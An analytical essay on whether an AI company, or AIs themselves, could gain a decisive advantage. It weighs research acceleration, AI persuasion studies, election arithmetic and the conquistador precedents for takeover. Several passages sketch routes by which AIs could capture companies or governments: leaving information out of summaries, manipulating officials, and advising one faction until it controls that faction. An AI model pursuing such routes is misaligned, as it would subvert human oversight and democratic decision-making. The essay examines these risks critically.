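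Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI company would keep its secrets better, because it has far less to guard than a whole economy and would need to do so for only a few years. A commenter on his review added that leaking and spying depend largely on social relations, which may not accelerate with technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but he was unsure that it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

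Comparisons with the atomic bomb may overstate how well a lead in AI would survive theft. A spy who brought home the bomb's design still needed factories to make plutonium. The product of AI research is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and a thief with enough computer chips could start using it almost immediately. The thief would still have to learn how to build the next model, and the leader's staff might have a much better feel for that. But if the stolen model could do most AI research itself, the thief would also have the tool that was making the leader faster.

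Staff who change employers also carry ideas with them, even without copying any files. An experienced researcher knows which approaches failed, and that knowledge can save a rival months of experiments. Ideas probably won't spread this way much faster when research speeds up, since people won't change jobs ten times as often just because research is ten times as fast.

Another way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The developer needs only ordinary access to the better model. Distillation transfers the better model's abilities more readily than the methods used to build it. A project can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it then gives up the income from selling access.

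Rivals can also rediscover an idea independently, and knowing that it works helps them a great deal. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its weights and a description of its training.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability by fitting different curves to past results and checking which best predicted results it had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, driven by reasoning models. The most important recent speed-up therefore began with a partly secret method and spread within months, which fits Kokotajlo's wind analogy better than his analogy of two cars.

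### Talent, computers and barriers

A leader can also lengthen its lead. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists several ways: a project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, it may gather more data as more people use its products, and large companies often lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to enter the market. Kokotajlo thought these effects would have to be very strong to keep the lead from shrinking.

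The calculation above assumes that both projects follow the same function *p*, which is no longer true if the leader has better staff and more money, or if regulation delays later entrants. If better staff and more money make the leader 20 per cent faster at every level of capability, its clock-time lead grows by about ten weeks for every year that it advances. A regulation that requires a year of paperwork from every later entrant adds a year to the lead at once.

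Some of these advantages are hard to combine with secrecy. A company that "goes quiet", as Kokotajlo imagined, stops collecting data from new users and has less to show the people it wants to recruit. It might still raise money by privately showing its results to a few investors.

Computing power is probably the most important advantage on the list in practice. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better AI brings a company more revenue, which it spends on chips and data to improve its AI further. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening inside individual companies, even though AI has had little measurable effect on the wider economy. Much of the money still comes from investors rather than customers, so a follower that investors believe in can also buy chips.

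Chips also affect how useful a stolen idea is. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improvements in AI methods have helped the largest training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, better methods raise capability only if the developer has enough computing power to use them. A follower with the leader's methods and a tenth of its chips would then remain behind, but the leader also could not pull far ahead by automating its research if its supply of chips stayed fixed.

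Obstacles to building data centres may therefore protect whoever is already ahead. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How far ahead the leaders are

The leads that outsiders can see are small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives chess-style Elo ratings from the Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models has answered better. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. At these ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent of the time.

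Votes on single answers probably understate the difference between models. Two models may explain a tax rule equally well, while only one can complete a week-long programming project. The scores also don't show how many months the follower needs to catch up.

The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anybody can download, gives a rough idea of how much secrecy is worth. According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 0.5 per cent in August 2024 and by 3.3 per cent in March 2026. The gap has not closed as progress has accelerated. It may have widened because private methods have begun to matter more, or only because the strongest developers have published fewer of their models.

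The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with several colleagues in 2025, places the competitors of its fictional leading company three to nine months behind. This range is an assumption, but it is useful for testing the argument. If all progress were private, a nine-month lead would satisfy the 30/*k* conjecture only if progress were at least 40 times faster than normal, and a three-month lead would require at least 120 times.

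### Models that only their makers can use

Public rankings leave out unreleased models. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had a much better model than the public for about seven months. A rival judging only by released products in February 2023 would have underestimated OpenAI.

The faster progress becomes, the more such a delay can conceal. At ten times the normal rate, a company that holds back a model for six months hides five years of normal progress. Public scores may still show the companies close together, because each chooses what to release and when. But a follower may also have an unreleased model, so the lead could instead be smaller than the scores suggest.

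Holding back a model also keeps more of the leader's progress private. Once a company sells access to a model, competitors may be able to use it to write code and plan experiments. Until then, only the company's own researchers get this help. If AI does most AI research, delaying release by a few months could therefore preserve a lead in the way Kokotajlo first imagined.

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine internal data on some of this hidden progress, including scores for unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic then withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap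 for others to go faster". He was worried about safety as well as competition, but either way Anthropic was deliberately keeping ideas about how to speed up AI research to itself.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

Kokotajlo's original argument is strongest if the leader's speedup comes from its own AI. Anthropic's figures suggest that this has begun. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* dates the lower figure to March instead. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

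Anthropic's 26 per cent and the 30 per cent in Kokotajlo's guess measure different things. Kokotajlo's figure is one company's share of all the relevant research in the world. Anthropic's is the share of its own research that AI leads, which could reach 100 per cent at every company at once without giving any of them an advantage.

It is also hard to tell how much this speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, though others at METR disagree with him.

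Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the rest of the job limits how much faster AI coding can make them. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes the coding instantaneous, they become only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has become the constraint at Anthropic, because people cannot review it as quickly as Claude writes it. Anthropic's AI agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

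In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In a review published in November, METR used Anthropic's own index of test results to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 times to allow for other sources of uncertainty.

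The two findings conflict less than they appear to. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. On that estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. However, ETV Bharat notes that METR also judged that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration.

METR's estimate could be too high because its index covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison. Anthropic's redactions also make the work hard for others to verify. Still, the estimate is much better evidence than the impressions of the staff, some of whom said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

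### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

The leader's own research would play a much larger role in a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define such an acceleration as one in which better AI keeps speeding up AI progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

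They estimate that the acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. At that threshold, one extra point leads to about 15 per cent more research effort, which eventually makes AI methods about 15 per cent more efficient. That adds roughly one more point, and the process repeats.

The figure seems to be lower. Anthropic engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, one extra point produces only about 0.6 of a further point, which produces about 0.3 more, and the effect dies away. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the figure lower still. But they also think the benefit from each point has been growing, so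 they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI research might also cross this threshold before anybody notices. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, similar to the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Progress may not look faster when the number first passes one, and it can be fast while the number is below one, for instance because companies are buying many more chips. The near-doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a number above or below one, though METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

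If the number did rise above one, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. Suppose that two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step too. The leader would be furthest ahead during such a spurt of progress, and the follower would gain on it afterwards by going through the same spurt. The leader might have only the few months of the spurt to use its advantage.

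The lead might also be confined to a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across all economically valuable work. They warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could still turn into large differences in power. That depends on what the leader can do with an AI that is years ahead at programming but only months ahead at dealing with people.

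So far, little of the acceleration seems to be exclusive to one company. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so at least one of Anthropic's closest rivals also relies on AI in its research. If the leader and the follower get similar help from AI at similar levels of capability, the follower takes as long as the leader did to make the same progress, and the lead stays the same length in time. If they also share most of their methods, the lead shrinks.

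At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a six-month lead would equal about 11 months of earlier progress if the speed-up were entirely private. If the speed-up were entirely shared, the lead would shrink to a little over three months. Both are far short of the 30 years of progress that Kokotajlo's conjecture requires. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within the next 12 months, so the pace could rise much further. But a lead of months would become decisive by Kokotajlo's standard only if the pace rose at least twentyfold from here and the speed-up stayed almost entirely private.

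## Gaining power by persuasion and manipulation

Small groups sometimes take control of much larger ones without fighting them. Kokotajlo relied on this when he answered Christiano's doubts about companies. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he pictures a company taking over the United States government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery", not by going to war with it. He usually assumes that AIs have already taken over the company itself.

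A short lead could be enough for a company that takes control of a government through persuasion, because it would only need to be better than its rivals at influencing people. It would not need weapons decades ahead of everyone else's. Kokotajlo says such takeovers are common, but to judge how easy they are, we would also need to know how many small groups tried and failed.

A company could try to change the minds of millions of voters, or win over a few officials, investors or executives. It could also use its AI to plan its political moves better than its opponents plan theirs.

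### Persuasion tools

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes several technologies that might help with persuasion. Analysers test which messages work on which groups. Feeders, such as search engines and social media feeds, choose what people read. Chatbots argue with people, and coaches tell a human user what to say. Most of these already exist in a weak form. Kokotajlo also speculates about drugs that make people suggestible and messages that could make another AI change sides.

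He thought it plausible that these tools would become powerful before AGI, because persuasion does not require an AI that can do everything else. A program can also learn from millions of conversations, far more than any propagandist could have. In his example, a tool discovers that if it flusters people from a certain group with a hard question, then expresses sympathy and changes the subject, half of them will accept a related argument a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise.

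Still, he thought progress would probably be slow and that defences would improve too. He worried that small advantages can compound. If people pass on one message 10 per cent more often than another in each round of sharing, it will have spread almost 11 times as widely after 25 rounds, provided there are still new people to reach.

Kokotajlo expected the largest ideologies to have the most money and data for improving their persuasion tools, which would leave the world with fewer, stronger ideologies. A reader suggested that the number might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo conceded that he might have emphasised the wrong thing. The reader's version is worse for a company seeking control, because people who had used these tools to strengthen their own beliefs would be hard to win over.

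### Changing the minds of voters and users

To gain power through public opinion, a company would have its AI talk to many people, shift their views, and then turn those views into votes or pressure on politicians. Researchers have measured the shift in views quite well.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

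| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement, compared with control | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

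The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When held to roughly human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

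This is not an advantage that only the leader would have, because a follower's model can also write quickly.

AI can also get people to act. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause,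 whereas changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not.

The activism that Kokotajlo mentions may therefore be easier than conversion. A company could look for people who already agree with it and use AI to get them to write to politicians or attend meetings. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and the researchers paid participants to take part. It is much less certain that AI could persuade people to do something demanding or risky.

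### How much a better model helps

A persuasive AI gives the leader an advantage only if it is more persuasive than the follower's. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. It estimated that a model trained with ten times as much effective compute would shift opinions by about 1.6 points more, and one trained with 100 times as much by about 3.2 points more.

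If the effective compute behind the best models grows tenfold each year, a six-month lead would be worth about 0.8 of a point. If progress became ten times faster for the leader alone, the same lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, or about 8 points. That would be a large advantage, but the estimate extrapolates the trend far beyond the models in the study, and there may be a limit to how far any argument can move people.

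How developers refine a model after its main training can matter more to its persuasiveness than its size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 of a point on average to commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

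A follower that refines its model well might therefore match or beat a leader with a larger one. Giving the AI a participant's earlier opinions, and in some versions their age and politics, added surprisingly little, about 0.4 of a point on average.

Persuasiveness also does not seem to have risen very quickly since then. The newer version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 12 points in the 2025 study, and the models in the 2026 policy experiments, some released about a year later, shifted opinions by about 13. The comparison is rough because the issues differed, and it probably favors the later models because they always used the most effective strategy from the earlier study, supplying as much information as possible.

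### From opinions to votes

Most of the AI's persuasive effect fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations on policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A company that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

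It is also hard to get people to talk to a chatbot at all. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates reaching voters from convincing them. In its first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, and 5 points of that increase remained after about a month. In a second experiment, a newer chatbot did no better than ordinary campaign adverts.

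These results look less favourable to AI than those of Hackenburg and colleagues, but the chatbots behaved very differently. Chen and colleagues told their chatbot to listen, sympathise and build rapport, and it typically wrote 258 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the AI that beat the debaters wrote in a single reply.

Chen and colleagues then advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (less than 1 per cent) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an advert that reached 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes.

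They estimated that each vote gained would cost between $48 and $74 with chatbots and $100 with conventional video adverts. They assumed that in a real campaign the adverts would retain only 1 per cent of their experimental effect, while the chatbot would retain all of its effect. The 12 experts they consulted gave a median estimate of 14 per cent for adverts. At that rate, a vote gained through adverts would cost about $7, much less than one gained through a chatbot.

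Evidence from real campaigns is even more discouraging. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and doorstep visits have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Campaigns often changed people's minds months beforehand, but the effect wore off before election day. The experiments compared voters randomly chosen for contact with other voters in the same election, so opposing campaigns cancelling each other out does not explain the result.

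Kalla and Broockman think that most voters follow their party, and that by election day they have already heard whatever a campaign could tell them. Contact from campaigns did make a difference in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. A company might therefore find it easier to sway a referendum on AI regulation than a presidential election. All these experiments predate today's chatbots, which may be more effective than leaflets or canvassers.

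### An example of a close election

Suppose that an AI company wants to help a candidate who is about to lose narrowly. The example makes the following assumptions:

- Five million people will vote, and the candidate is behind by 49.5 to 50.5 per cent, or 50,000 votes.
- Everyone the AI persuades switches from the opponent, which closes the gap by two votes. The company therefore needs to persuade just over 25,000 people.
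- Each person has at most one conversation, about five weeks before the election.
- An advert for the chatbot reaches every voter, and 0.9 per cent of them have a real conversation with it. Alternatively, the company already runs an AI assistant that half of all voters use, and it raises the election with every one of them.
- A conversation changes the votes of 5 per cent of people, the same as the lasting effect on opinions about college fees. With the experts' 14 per cent discount for real campaigns, which they gave for video adverts, it changes the votes of 0.7 per cent.

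| Situation | Conversations | Share who switch | Voters who switch | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised chatbot, full effect | 45,000 | 5% | 2,250 | 4,500 votes |
| Advertised chatbot, discounted effect | 45,000 | 0.7% | 315 | 630 votes |
| Popular assistant, full effect | 2.5 million | 5% | 125,000 | 250,000 votes |
| Popular assistant, discounted effect | 2.5 million | 0.7% | 17,500 | 35,000 votes |
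| Popular assistant, discounted effect, against a rival | 2.5 million on each side | 0.7% against 0.6% | 2,500 net | 5,000 votes |

The advertised chatbot does not overturn the 50,000-vote gap even with its full effect. The popular assistant overturns it easily with the full effect. The discounted effect is too small, though it would be enough if the gap were 30,000 votes. In the last row, a rival reaches just as many voters with a slightly less persuasive model, and almost all of the company's gain disappears. If the true effect on votes is zero, as Kalla and Broockman found for ordinary campaigning, the company gains nothing in any of these cases.

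In this example, the number of people the company can reach matters far more than a small difference in persuasiveness. A company with a popular assistant and a slightly worse model would beat one with the best model and no users. This is a problem for a leader that stops selling its AI in order to protect its secrets, because it also gives up its audience.

A company that supplies the same AI to both campaigns can still have an advantage because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, it can decide which positions the model will argue for. But this control helps the company only if the campaigns have no good alternative, and the success of the small open-weight model suggests that they would often have one.

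The company would also have to avoid a backlash. In the experiment on college fees, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human, so labelling it as an AI would do little to protect voters. But if people discovered that a company had secretly told its assistant to favour a candidate, users might leave, and the candidate's opponents would have a strong reason to regulate the company. Millions of people would have records of their conversations, which journalists could compare for signs of bias.

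Even an open campaign can fail. In March 2024, the video app TikTok urged its American users to call Congress to oppose a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell it. Users flooded congressional offices with calls, but a House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to none.

Getting its candidate elected would not give the company control of the government either. The new leader could ignore the company once in office, and courts, legislators and officials could all resist. The company would need some lasting hold over the people who make decisions.

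### Influence on a few decision-makers

Influencing a few powerful people avoids the problem of reaching millions. The company would learn what each person wants and fears, find a way to talk to them regularly, and try to get a particular decision, such as a contract or an exemption from a law. A small advantage can be enough, because one changed vote may decide the outcome.

Suppose a committee of nine is about to reject a proposal by five votes to four. If the company has a 5 per cent chance of changing the mind of each opponent, independently of the others, it has a 23 per cent chance of changing at least one and winning the vote. But controlling a government takes many decisions. If the company had to win five such votes in a row, its chance of success would be about one in 1,700.

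These odds would be much better if the company first won over someone who appoints the others. This is probably the best case for Kokotajlo's claim that small groups can capture large organisations, because most people in a hierarchy follow instructions and only a few need persuading. This approach fails if those few answer to others who remain unconvinced, such as voters, judges or party colleagues.

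The post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets for an AI only slightly more persuasive than people. These leaders tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like everyone else they are biased in favour of things they helped to create. AIs might therefore gain control of a company before the company controls anything else.

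None of the experiments above tried to change the decision of an official or an executive. Their participants were mostly talking to strangers about questions in which they had no stake. A minister deciding on a contract has advisers, a reputation to protect and rival companies eager to point out mistakes. But a minister who uses the same AI every day to summarise reports and draft speeches may come to trust it much more than they would a stranger. The AI could also influence decisions without arguing for anything, by leaving information out of a summary.

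The weak results for personalisation are therefore only partly reassuring. They show that a few facts about someone's age and politics are of little use in one short conversation, but an assistant that had read years of a person's correspondence would have far more information about them.

Kokotajlo's speculation about messages that make an AI change sides also applies to AIs that advise governments. A company that stole a copy of a government's AI adviser could test enormous numbers of messages on it until it found one that produced the advice the company wanted. Nobody can do this to a human adviser. The government could protect itself by consulting several different AIs, as long as the same message did not work on all of them.

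Investors are probably harder to mislead for long than politicians. In a discussion of his post, Kokotajlo said he thought business and the stock market were on the whole guided by the truth, whereas religion and politics were not. An investor who believes a false claim about a product eventually loses money, but a voter or politician who believes one about the risks of AI may learn that it was false only after the point of no return, or never.

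### Better strategic advice

The leading company could also use AI to plan its strategy. It would give the AI information about its opponents, the law and public opinion, and the AI would recommend which officials to approach, which allies to seek and when to act. Because people would do the persuading, outsiders might never learn that an AI had made the plan.

Political professionals could be much better at winning votes. In a summary of their research for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting those voters gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition would have. At that rate, 500,000 conversations would gain 28,000 more votes, which is more than half of the gap in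 the example above.

But to learn this, Working America had to send people to talk to voters and measure the results, and the method found persuadable groups in only some elections. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person would still have to wait for voters to answer. It might need fewer experiments, or be able to learn from conversations its company had already recorded. Otherwise, a lead of a few months could run out before the AI learned which of its plans worked.

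People may also be unable to use the advice. Before competing against AI again, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have said instead. They then made about 50% more claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. The coaching could not make them type faster, but typing speed matters less to a plan for dealing with a legislature, so this experiment is probably weak evidence about the value of AI advice on strategy.

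How much better the leader's advice has to be to give it an advantage depends on the situation. If a slightly worse AI would recommend the same plan, the leader gains nothing from having the better one. But the better AI could be worth a great deal if it finds an opportunity that every rival has missed, such as a gap in the law or an official nobody else has thought to approach. The advantage would last until rivals noticed the opportunity too, which might happen as soon as the leader acted on it.

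The leader also takes a risk by relying on such advice. If its AI plans far better than its executives do, they cannot easily tell whether a plan serves the company or the AI. As the advice kept working, they would have good reason to follow it more often. By the time the company had real influence over a government, its executives might be making few of its decisions.

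## Taking power by force or by capturing a state

A project that cannot gain power by persuasion might still take it by force, with its own weapons or with the army of a government it has captured. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, disputes the common objection that the project would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He gives three examples from the early sixteenth century in which small European forces defeated much larger opponents. He thinks the Europeans had better technology and strategy than their opponents, but not by much. If he is right, an AI might not need overwhelming superiority to take over the world.

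### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a visitor, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for several months. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large as his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital then rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 and captured the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

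Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months before murdering him. The Spaniards then governed through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

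Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him. Kokotajlo overstates Afonso's success when he says the plan was complete by 1513. Afonso had captured Goa and Malacca, but he failed to take Aden that year, so merchants could still use the Red Sea route.

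Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He argues that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans also had more experience with such situations. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

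In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk later that year, Kokotajlo described conquest as a way of getting people to obey. A conqueror wins a small battle, gains allies and uses them to win a larger one. People join partly because they expect others to join. An AI might similarly gain power by advising one human faction in its struggle with others. The faction would win, and by then the AI would be making the faction's decisions.

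### Disease, allies and technology

Several readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquerors succeeded. Smallpox killed a large part of Mexico's population in 1520, including the new emperor. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading three history books.

Kokotajlo tested his view by recording predictions before he read a nineteenth-century history of both conquests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he concluded that Cortés would have had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning without the smallpox epidemic, and possibly more than 50 per cent. Cortés was already ruling through the emperor before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed Cortés's allies too. However, Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, and a reader pointed out that historians have since found much better evidence.

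The historian Philip Hoffman also thinks disease doesn't fully explain European conquest. In History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, he notes that Europeans colonised India even though Indians had the same immunity as Europeans.

The Spaniards' local allies are a bigger problem for the story of a tiny force defeating an empire. Restall (2023), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. The Tlaxcalans, rivals of the Aztecs, outnumbered the Spaniards 50 to one during the war, according to KCRW's *500 Years Later, The Spanish Conquest Of Mexico Is Still Being Debated*. An Oxford University Press blog post (2021) also rejects the idea that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire.

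Kokotajlo can accept that Cortés depended on local allies, because winning allies is central to his account. The Tlaxcalans supplied most of the soldiers, yet Spain ended up ruling Mexico. But their role makes the comparison between 500 men and several million people misleading. Cortés joined a conflict between large, roughly matched sides and tipped the balance. An AI would need a similar opportunity, such as a political faction or a state that wanted its help badly enough to ignore the danger.

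Historians also disagree about how good the Europeans' technology was. In *Collections*, the military historian Bret Devereaux (2021) argues that Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology. He thinks the decisive advantages were mostly old ones, such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations. Roman legions had many of these, though they could not have crossed the Atlantic.

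Kokotajlo drew up a similar list from his reading, with horses first, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought boats built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might have been essential. But he does not think these advantages were overwhelming. The Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

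If Devereaux is right, the conquests of Mexico and Peru are weak evidence about modest leads, because the Spaniards' lead was enormous. The Portuguese had a much smaller lead in the Indian Ocean and gained a chain of ports rather than an empire. *Myths of military revolution*, by the political scientist Jason Sharman, argues that European expansion before the Industrial Revolution depended on local allies and on deference to powerful non-Western states. Hoffman disagrees and considers the European lead in guns and armed ships critical.

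One of Kokotajlo's readers denied that Cortés and Pizarro had conquered these regions, since most of the people there remained outside Spanish control for a long time. Kokotajlo replied that people have lost once they no longer have a realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences arrive a century later. This seems right, and it is the same idea as his point of no return. But the date when that chance disappears is hard to identify even in hindsight. Manco Inca's rebellion, for example, began four years after Pizarro's ambush and might have succeeded.

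The three cases are good evidence that a group can take over a state without first becoming stronger than it, but weak evidence that a small technological lead is enough. The conquistadors also faced no risk of retaliation against Spain or Portugal, an advantage that no attacker would have against a major power today.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, but it did not take over the world. It did not even stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

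One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. *The Origins of Overkill* (David Alan Rosenberg, 1983), a history of American nuclear planning, gives totals of two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military kept the bombs in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

It was also uncertain whether those bombers could reach their targets, and what would happen if they did. In 1949, a committee of American officers studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

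American leaders also had political and moral reasons for restraint. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025 that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. He said they also did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

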